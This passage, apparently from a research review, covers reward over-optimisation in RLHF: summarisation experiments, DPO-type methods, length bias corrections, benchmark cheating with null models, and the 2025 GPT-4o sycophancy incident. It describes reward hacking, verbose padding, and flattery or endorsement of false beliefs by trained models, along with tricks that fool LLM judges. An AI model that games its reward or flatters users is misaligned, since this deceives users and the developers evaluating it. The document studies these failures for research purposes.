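The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of $\sqrt{\log M}$ against $\log M$ departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its range. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the two larger proxies better when the labels were noiseless, but $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when they were noisy. Each fit used ten reward models and two free constants, and it tested only how the peak depends on $M$, not the full formula with both $M$ and $K$.

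The formula also differs in shape from the curves of Gao and colleagues, because its ceiling levels off as $K$ grows, while their curves eventually fall. The actual gold reward could still fall beneath a flat ceiling, but the ceiling doesn't explain why it would.

The ideal proxy in the proof gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets the average score. Optimising this proxy harder can't lower the expected gold reward, because the proxy score equals the gold reward on average. Once the policy has found the response this proxy scores highest, further drift brings no gain. But a trained reward model may give unfamiliar responses high scores that no comparison supports, and a policy allowed to drift further will move towards them. Limited data alone therefore produces a plateau, and the decline comes from the reward model's overconfidence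 about unfamiliar responses.

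## Reddit summarisation: comparing methods at equal drift

Two years before Gao and colleagues built their simulated judge, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to rate policies that had drifted increasingly far from the same supervised model. The task was to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) to their long posts. From about three million posts they kept 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and they released almost 65,000 human comparisons of summaries. Later researchers reused this data, so several training methods can be compared on the same task.

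### How people rated over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues' main result was a single score, the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred a model's summary to the one written by the original poster. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback scored 61%, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In a separate experiment, they tested how far they could push the optimisation by training policies with PPO against an earlier reward model, using a range of KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

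Human preference peaked under light optimisation. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less, while the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with human preference, so a developer choosing between two policies would have done better to pick the lower-scoring one.

The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the supervised model. Over a summary of about 50 tokens that is 5 nats per token, so the policy made a typical token roughly 150 times as probable as the supervised model did. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Most of its other summaries followed the same template, in which somebody stubbornly does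 something despite a reasonable compromise, "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the poster begs for help with an obscenely described "policy". The researchers note that these summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

A test of the reward models suggests that the begging arose because the smaller one favoured it. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about two-thirds of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter one preferred it only a quarter of the time.

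The same project shows why methods should be compared at equal drift instead of at equal penalty. Three PPO runs against one reward model differed in their penalty coefficient:

| Penalty coefficient | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving the coefficient multiplied the drift by five. The two final policies were trained against later reward models with a coefficient of 0.05. The policy with 1.3 billion parameters drifted 18 nats, and the one with 6.7 billion drifted 14.

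Comparing methods at equal drift has limits when they work in very different ways. When summaries from PPO and best-of-n had the same average reward, labellers judged them similar in quality, although PPO had drifted further. Gao and colleagues later got a similar result with their simulated judge.

Even two versions of PPO can differ a good deal. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced the effect of model size on this task with Pythia, a family of open language models, and listed more than 20 implementation details.

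### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests whether this prevents over-optimisation. It covers three algorithms that depend on the same margin $m$, the expression inside $\sigma$ in DPO's loss. Fine-tuning changes the log-probability of both responses in a pair, and $m$ is the preferred response's change minus the rejected response's change, all multiplied by $\beta$.

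| Algorithm | Loss | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | Always pushes it up, with less and less force |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | $(m-1)^2$ | Pushes it towards 1 from either side |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | Pushes it up until it reaches 1 |

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 Reddit comparisons. They used seven values of $\beta$ for each algorithm and size, for a total of 63 runs. Each run made one pass through the data, and they also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones, and the researchers plotted the policies' win rates against KL divergence.

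For all three algorithms, win rate rose with drift and then fell. The smallest models drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO drifted less than the others at the same $\beta$, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with another model, Gemma 2, on a dialogue dataset.

The decline often started well before the end of the data. Runs with loose limits on drift (wide KL budgets) did best after the first quarter of the data, or about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse as their KL divergence grew. This follows the paper's main text, but according to an appendix caption, the decline was most marked under low KL budgets. No run used a comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

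With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points. If a run's true win rate never changed and its five measurements had independent errors, the best of the five would overstate it by 3 or 4 points on average. But chance peaks would be scattered across the epoch, so a peak that keeps appearing in the first quarter is probably real.

The researchers also fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for RL to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, which is the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, did about as well. The results therefore support using the square root as the horizontal axis, but they don't show whether the RL formula or the best-of-n formula fits better.

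Longer summaries are an obvious possible cause of the over-optimisation, because DPO is known to amplify a preference for length in its training data. The researchers added a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Win rates were higher after correcting for length, but at low drift they were below those of ordinary training. Over-optimisation remained and may have got worse, so length was not the only feature the policies were exploiting.

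### Why the training loss did not reveal the decline

A developer without a judge might instead watch the two training statistics that DPO-type methods provide, the loss and the implicit accuracy. Implicit accuracy is the share of preference pairs with a positive margin $m$, meaning the pairs that the policy ranks correctly when used as its own reward model.

Implicit accuracy was not much use for predicting win rate, and the loss was no better. For DPO and SLiC, implicit accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models were better at both ranking and writing. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

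*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy has raised or lowered the probabilities of the first two by the same factor, regardless of how much probability is left for the third.

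If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, these policies all have the same loss:

| First response | Second response | Third response | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The last policy almost always gives an answer that nobody has judged. Its drift is higher, but its loss is the same. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible summaries, so probability can move to far more unjudged responses than in this three-response example. When the researchers trained a small network on a single preference in a toy task, all three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

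The probability of the preferred summaries fell both while win rates were improving and after they had peaked, so a fall alone doesn't show when to stop.

### Training on new responses or old ones

DPO-type methods are usually offline, meaning they learn from a fixed set of responses. In online methods, the current policy generates new responses during training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two at matched KL divergence. It wasn't obvious that either should do better, because the preference model that labels the online method's new responses learns from the same comparisons as the offline policy, so the online method has no extra human judgements.

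The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled the Reddit comparisons and three dialogue datasets. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the new labels with the IPO loss. The online method first trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those labels. Its policy then generated pairs of responses, the proxy chose the better response in each pair, and the policy trained on these choices with the same IPO loss. The golden model judged both methods on 2,048 prompts by comparing their responses with those of a strong policy trained on the golden model's preferences.

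Both methods improved and then over-optimised. At a given KL divergence, the online method generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, with one of the larger gaps on Reddit summaries. Because the two methods share a loss and differ only in where the responses come from, KL divergence is a fairer basis for comparing them than for comparing PPO with best-of-n.

The amount of tuning affects this comparison, as it does any frontier. Tang and colleagues used one group of settings for the online method but pooled offline runs with several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths. Picking the best points from many runs favours the offline method, which makes the online lead more convincing. However, the online settings came partly from earlier work that had tuned them extensively on the same task. The graph also doesn't show that the online method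 needs more compute.

To find the cause, they next saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. This brought little improvement on Reddit summaries, so training on the same responses was not enough. Pairs written by the finished online policy didn't help much either, even though those responses were much better. The most reliable improvement came from pairs written by a model close to the policy's starting point.

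The three-response example suggests one reason, which is that an offline policy can move probability to a response that nobody compared, and nothing in its data will correct the mistake. If an online policy does this, it will soon generate that response, and the proxy will score it. That score may be wrong, which would explain why online training also over-optimises eventually.

The experiment also gave further evidence against using implicit accuracy to choose between policies. On the relabelled data, offline policies ranked 60–70% of pairs correctly and online policies slightly under 50%, even though the online policies wrote better responses.

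### Starting from half-written summaries

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, changed where the policy starts writing during PPO training. Ordinarily, the policy sees a post and writes the whole summary. In their method, DR-PO, it also sees the opening of a human-written summary, cut off at a random point, and writes the rest. The policy therefore practises continuing good summaries that it might rarely have started by itself. Unlike Elastic Reset, DR-PO doesn't reset the policy's weights, only the point in the text where it starts writing.

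They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models with three random seeds, and GPT-4 compared summaries of 600 test posts with the human-written ones:

| Method | Win rate | Reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 31.6 ± 0.2% | −0.51 ± 0.04 | |
| DPO | 52.6 ± 0.4% | | 37.3 ± 2.0 |
| PPO | 62.3 ± 2.5% | 1.17 ± 0.13 | 16.3 ± 1.5 |
| DR-PO | 70.2 ± 1.7% | 1.52 ± 0.09 | 16.8 ± 0.8 |

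PPO and DR-PO ended at nearly the same drift, so their rewards can be compared directly. DR-PO's was higher by 0.35, and the win rate provides a check on whether that gain was real. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two win rates against the same human summaries imply a gap of

$$\log\frac{0.702}{0.298} - \log\frac{0.623}{0.377} \approx 0.35.$$

GPT-4's judgements therefore support about all of the extra reward. The match is this close partly by luck, given the spread between seeds, but it is good evidence that DR-PO was not simply better at exploiting the reward model. The same calculation puts PPO's gain over the supervised model at 1.27, compared with 1.68 in reward. Reward hacking may explain some of that shortfall, but some would appear even with a perfect reward model, because averaging over posts with different reward gaps pulls the overall win rate towards 50%.

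Chang and colleagues also plotted reward against KL divergence, and DR-PO was ahead at most KL values. They made the graph by grouping test scores by KL divergence, not by varying the penalty or saving checkpoints. It therefore shows how reward and drift vary among the outputs of trained policies. A developer can't deploy only the low-drift outputs, and the graph doesn't show what reward PPO would get if it were trained to drift less.

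### How the ranking depends on the stopping rule

In a smaller experiment with one seed, Chang and colleagues varied the share of practice summaries that began with human text. When that share is zero, the method is ordinary PPO.

| Share begun with human text | KL divergence (nats) | Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.08 | 1.14 | 60.7% |
| 25% | 14.77 | 1.28 | 61.7% |
| 50% | 15.63 | 1.28 | 66.5% |
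| 75% | 14.32 | 1.25 | 64.3% |
| 100% | 16.65 | 1.47 | 68.5% |

With no limit on drift, the 100% setting is best by both reward and win rate. With a limit of 15 nats, only the 25% and 75% settings qualify, and 25% has the higher reward but the lower win rate. With a limit of 16 nats, the 50% setting also qualifies. It ties for the highest reward and has the best win rate.

The frontier also depends on whether the vertical axis is reward or win rate. On reward, the 25% setting is on the frontier and dominates the 50% setting, which has the same reward and more drift. On win rate, the 50% setting is on the frontier and the 25% setting is not. Ordinary PPO is on neither frontier, so the case for using some human text holds on both measures. The order of the middle settings is much less certain, because with 600 posts the difference between two win rates has a standard error of nearly 3 points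 if the results are treated as unpaired.

All five policies were measured after two epochs, and the choice of checkpoint can also change a ranking. In the DPO-type experiments, runs with loose limits peaked a quarter of the way through the data. Their later decline counts against them in a ranking at the last checkpoint but not at the best one. A comparison at a fixed KL divergence may pair an early checkpoint from a loose run with a late one from a tight run.

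IPO drifts less than DPO at the same $\beta$, so comparing their last checkpoints can mislead. IPO will tend to look better if DPO has passed its peak. If $\beta$ is so large that neither has reached its peak, DPO may look better simply because it has drifted further. Ranking the algorithms by their best checkpoints avoids both problems, but a developer needs a trustworthy judge to find those checkpoints.

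DPO's poor result against PPO may have a similar explanation. Its policy had drifted more than twice as far, and a single endpoint isn't enough to tell whether an earlier checkpoint or a stronger penalty would have done better. A 2025 ranking by Spangher and colleagues put DPO ahead of PPO on Reddit summaries, but it used different models, judges and baselines, and it didn't plot results against drift, which could have helped explain the disagreement.

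### GPT-4 in place of human judges

The curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC use GPT-4's preference as the gold reward, although people supplied the training labels. This can distort the curves. If GPT-4 marks down something the labellers liked, a policy that learns the labellers' preferences will lose win rate, and the graph will show over-optimisation where there is none. If GPT-4 shares the labellers' weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers, the curve may turn down too late or not at all.

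In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, which removes the first problem, a mismatch between labellers and judge. Their offline curves still fell, so that mismatch probably does not fully explain the decline in DPO-type methods. Ackermann and colleagues used a similar arrangement in their 2026 comparison of Reference Resets with a KL penalty on Reddit posts. In both cases, though, the gold model is itself trained and has its own faults.

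Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In the 2020 project, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons and with their labellers on 77%. Two labellers agreed 71% of the time when both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but only about 60% of the time, with a standard error of 6 points, when both came from the model trained on human feedback. ROUGE, the word-overlap score, agreed with labellers on 57% of the supervised model's pairs and 50% of the feedback-trained model's pairs, which is chance level.

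A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary summaries may therefore do much worse on summaries from a heavily optimised policy. Checking this requires human comparisons at several levels of drift, including some past the apparent peak. Stiennon and colleagues collected human ratings at increasing levels of optimisation for PPO and best-of-n, but their work came before DPO-type methods. The peaks for DPO, IPO and SLiC were found using GPT-4 as the judge, and human preference could peak at lower or higher drift.

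## When the test shares the reward model's bias: answer length and flattery

A test judged by a different model or by different people can still favour the same irrelevant feature as the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores a response as $q + af$, where $q is the response's quality and $f$ is a feature that doesn't help the reader, such as padding. A separate judge scores it as $q + bf$. If $a = b = 0.5$ and fine-tuning raises $f$ by 2 without changing $q$, both scores rise by 1, and the judge seems to confirm the gain. A larger test set doesn't help, because the judge favours $f$ on every prompt, so the errors don't average out.

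### How much of the reward came from longer answers

RLHF tends to make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward this added length explains. They trained LLaMA-7B models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human comparisons of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (StackExchange), and conversations in which a language model was prompted to write a better and a worse reply (RLCD).

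The researchers sorted answers from before and after PPO into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each group. With $n_b$ answers in group $b$, the gain at equal length is

$$\frac{\sum_b n_b\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)}{\sum_b n_b}.$$

The rest of the gain comes from writing more answers in the longer, higher-scoring groups.

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
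|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with three times the KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT answers much shorter. The share of the gain that length did not explain was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for StackExchange and 19% for RLCD, so length still explained most of the gain on two of the three datasets. The StackExchange answers had little room to grow because they started close to the length limit. Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on StackExchange questions, so some of the reward in their comparison of PPO with Elastic Reset may have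 come from length too.

Most of the length bias arose in the reward models. People comparing WebGPT answers chose the longer one only 55.7% of the time, yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models through training and found that their predictions had low confidence on most pairs. The confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, and most of the confident but wrong ones did too.

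Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed effects. On StackExchange, the resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and a simulated judge preferred it to the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had learned almost nothing. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly fell.

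### A reward that only counted tokens

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when the answer has the target length $L$, which is between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. In the test, AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, compared each policy's answers to 500 prompts with those of the supervised model. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

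| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test could not distinguish a learned reward from a token count. A developer who saw only WebGPT's 58% would have had no reason to think the reward model had learned anything beyond length.

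Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may also like long answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won 48% of comparisons with an average of 141 tokens, while the policy trained on length won 56% with 118. Removing the KL penalty made that policy's answers longer and less likely to win. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, which the supervised model rarely wrote, so the policy lengthens its answers with more description instead. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful to readers, but a win rate can't show how much.

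### ODIN and a frontier of score against length

Comparing policies at equal length removes much of this ambiguity. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, drew frontiers with a GPT-4 score on the vertical axis and average response length on the horizontal one. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses to 300 prompts with those of the starting model, Vicuna-7B, and saw each pair in both orders. The score was

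$$50 + 100\times\frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}.$$

If GPT-4 adds a bonus proportional to answer length, two policies with the same average length receive the same average bonus, so any gap between their average scores has another cause.

ODIN itself is a reward model that separates length from quality. An ordinary reward model has one output layer, or head, and ODIN has two on the same network. Their outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length, must add up to a reward that predicts the labellers' choices. A further loss shapes each head:

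$$\left|\rho(r^Q, \text{length})\right| - \rho(r^L, \text{length}),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. Minimising it drives the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards 1. A third loss keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they rely on different features. The length head absorbs the choices that length explains, and Chen and colleagues discard it before training the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

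On a held-out set of human comparisons, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with ODIN had a higher frontier than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. The search for good baselines used more compute and covered extra settings, such as an explicit length penalty, which makes ODIN's lead more convincing. Eight students also compared policies at three matched lengths and preferred ODIN's at each length.

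A capability benchmark would not have shown the difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the starting model and all six fine-tuned policies the researchers tested scored between 49.7% and 50.0%.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that the reward ignores length. When people had preferred the longer response, ODIN agreed with them 82.4% of the time. When they had preferred the shorter one, it agreed only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. Some imbalance is natural, because longer responses are often better and an imperfect judge of quality will make more mistakes on the exceptions. But the loss also measures correlation across responses to many different prompts, which can hide a preference for length within each prompt:

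| | Length (tokens) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, response A | 100 | 0.5 |
| Easy prompt, response B | 200 | 1.5 |
| Hard prompt, response A | 300 | 0 |
| Hard prompt, response B | 400 | 1 |

Over all four responses the correlation is zero, but best-of-n would pick the longer response to both prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this weakness in a different correction, which calibrates the rewards after training. With 64 candidate responses to each prompt, this correction cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n chooses between, it could still leave rewards dependent on length or overcorrect.

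### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A frontier needs several checkpoints from each method, but leaderboards usually have one finished model from each developer. AlpacaEval, a widely used leaderboard, gives each model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers with baseline answers it also wrote. Its creators did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers at first, because people in their data showed a similar bias. Once developers competed on the leaderboard, models could gain far more from long answers than human preferences would justify.

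Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for length with a regression. It predicts the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the baseline's, and $\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)$ is the standard deviation of that difference over the instructions. The $\theta$ terms represent overall ability, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms represent how strongly difficulty affects each model. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence changes its value much less than the first.

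After fitting the regression to the judge's decisions, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions. This estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Suppose $\phi = 1$ and a model is as good as the baseline, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, which gives a raw win rate of 68%. The length-controlled win rate is 50%.

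Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling the same models to be concise or detailed. Depending on the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also moved an older version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, up 20 places on the leaderboard. The largest drops were among open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if they had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

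AlpacaEval's ranking also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, with a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is probable but not certain. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena only a "silver standard" because its visitors may judge by surface features. If a confident tone sways both the voters and GPT-4, that shared bias raises the correlation.

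The correction can itself be exploited. Someone could cut a weak model's answers down to a few characters, except where they are good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%.

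### High scores that length control did not prevent

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction. A human reader would have rejected these answers at once, but one null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, at the top of the leaderboard. Null models also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which also use a language model as judge.

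The null models show that these scores can be very high even when the answers have no quality. But the models were designed to fool the judge, so they don't show that ordinary RLHF would find the same weakness.

Ordinary training produced a milder case. Lambert's Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF roundup* describes PPO models that his team trained from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". This is one researcher's impression, without length measurements, but it can happen because setting the regression's length term to zero removes the advantage of long answers without penalizing them. The score estimates how the model would do if it wrote less, but users still get the long answers.

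Researchers were still using these tests in 2026, when *SP^2DPO*, which proposes a variant of DPO, reported both raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. *One Bias After Another* likens length control to the pooled corrections it criticises, because length control adjusts a whole system's win rate, but describes it as useful for reducing the effect of verbosity on leaderboards. AlpacaEval's own documentation, in a copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms, warns that automatic judges may prefer style to factual accuracy. A length-controlled score is therefore reasonable evidence for comparing two similar methods, provided that the raw score and average length appear beside it.

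### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery is harder to measure than answer length. It is usually called sycophancy, a term that also covers agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and encouraging bad ideas. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who judge the responses. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, exposed users to this behavior.

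According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several separately developed changes into one model, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a new reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, to the existing signals in reinforcement learning.

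Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had research under way on related problems, but its launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. It went with the favourable results and launched the model despite the testers' unease.

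The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

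The new reward was built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI lists among its A/B test measures, alongside side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The A/B test was therefore not fully independent of the reward, even though ordinary users were judging the model in real conversations. If users give more thumbs-up to flattering answers, training on their feedback makes the model flatter more, and the extra approval then counts as an improvement in the A/B test.

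OpenAI knew less about what caused the sycophancy than about how its checks had failed. It knew what it had changed, what the tests had shown and which evaluation was missing. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

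OpenAI had been more definite three days earlier in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave no measurements in either post and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The case is therefore strong evidence that favourable evaluations and A/B tests can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up data caused it.

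The company promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models early, and weight feedback towards long-term satisfaction. The last change would address the shared bias only if flattery sways users' later judgements less than their immediate ones.

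### How a slight preference for agreement grows

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found a bias toward flattery in existing human comparisons, where people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Replacing an automatic judge with people would therefore not remove the bias.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how optimisation enlarges such a preference. Let $A$ be 1 when a response endorses the user's stated belief and 0 when it doesn't, and let $s = 1/\beta$ as before. For the exact solution $\pi_s \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{sr}$, the rate of endorsement changes as

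$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[A] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(A, r).$$

At the start of optimisation, the covariance is the one under the reference policy. If $p$ is the reference policy's rate of endorsement, it equals

$$p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 0]\right).$$

Sycophancy therefore begins to rise whenever the reward model gives endorsing responses a higher average score than the others.

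A small reward gap can make a policy much more likely to endorse a false belief. Suppose the reference policy endorses the belief in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores each endorsement 0.2 higher than each correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to only a 55% preference for the endorsement. But at $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the optimal policy endorses the belief 65% of the time.

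Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty to subtract from the reward of responses that endorse the user's view, just large enough to stop sycophancy increasing. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence, among all policies that don't increase sycophancy, to the one that training would otherwise have produced. In the example, the penalty would be 0.2. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration tested. Applying the penalty requires a way to recognise endorsement, which is the measurement that OpenAI's launch process lacked.

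### Choosing the second axis

These cases limit what a curve of reward against KL divergence can show. In the example above, moving from 20% to 65% endorsement takes only about 0.5 nats on the prompts concerned, and much less when averaged over all prompts. KL divergence can also miss changes in length. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, average length on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120, but on RLCD length rose from 94 to 97 even though the reward fell. Chen and colleagues found that a stronger penalty prevented very long responses but lowered the score GPT-4 gave, because the policy stayed closer to the starting model.

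The second axis should therefore measure the suspected exploit directly, which for verbosity means average answer length. For sycophancy, a developer could ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion added, and record how often the answer changes to match the opinion. Plotting user approval against that rate would show whether a new model gets more approval at the same level of agreement or only by agreeing more. Controlling one feature may not fix the underlying problem, since length regularisation in DPO-type training did not eliminate over-optimisation on Reddit summaries.

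The main objection to all such corrections is that they deal only with biases somebody has already noticed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure instead of removing it. If a length penalty stops padding from raising the reward, the policy can still raise it through any other feature that the reward model overrates. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) covers several features that could play this role, including jargon and vagueness. For vagueness, it compares pairs of answers of roughly the same length, one broad and shallow and the other concrete. A graph with length on the horizontal axis would put both answers at almost the same position along that axis.

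*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how an unmeasured bias can look like competence. It tested models that judge answers to questions about images, and found that they favoured answers that looked more informative. In the original data, the more informative answer was correct 68% of the time, so a judge could score 68% by always picking it without looking at the image. The models were right in more than 65% of cases. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was correct only half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

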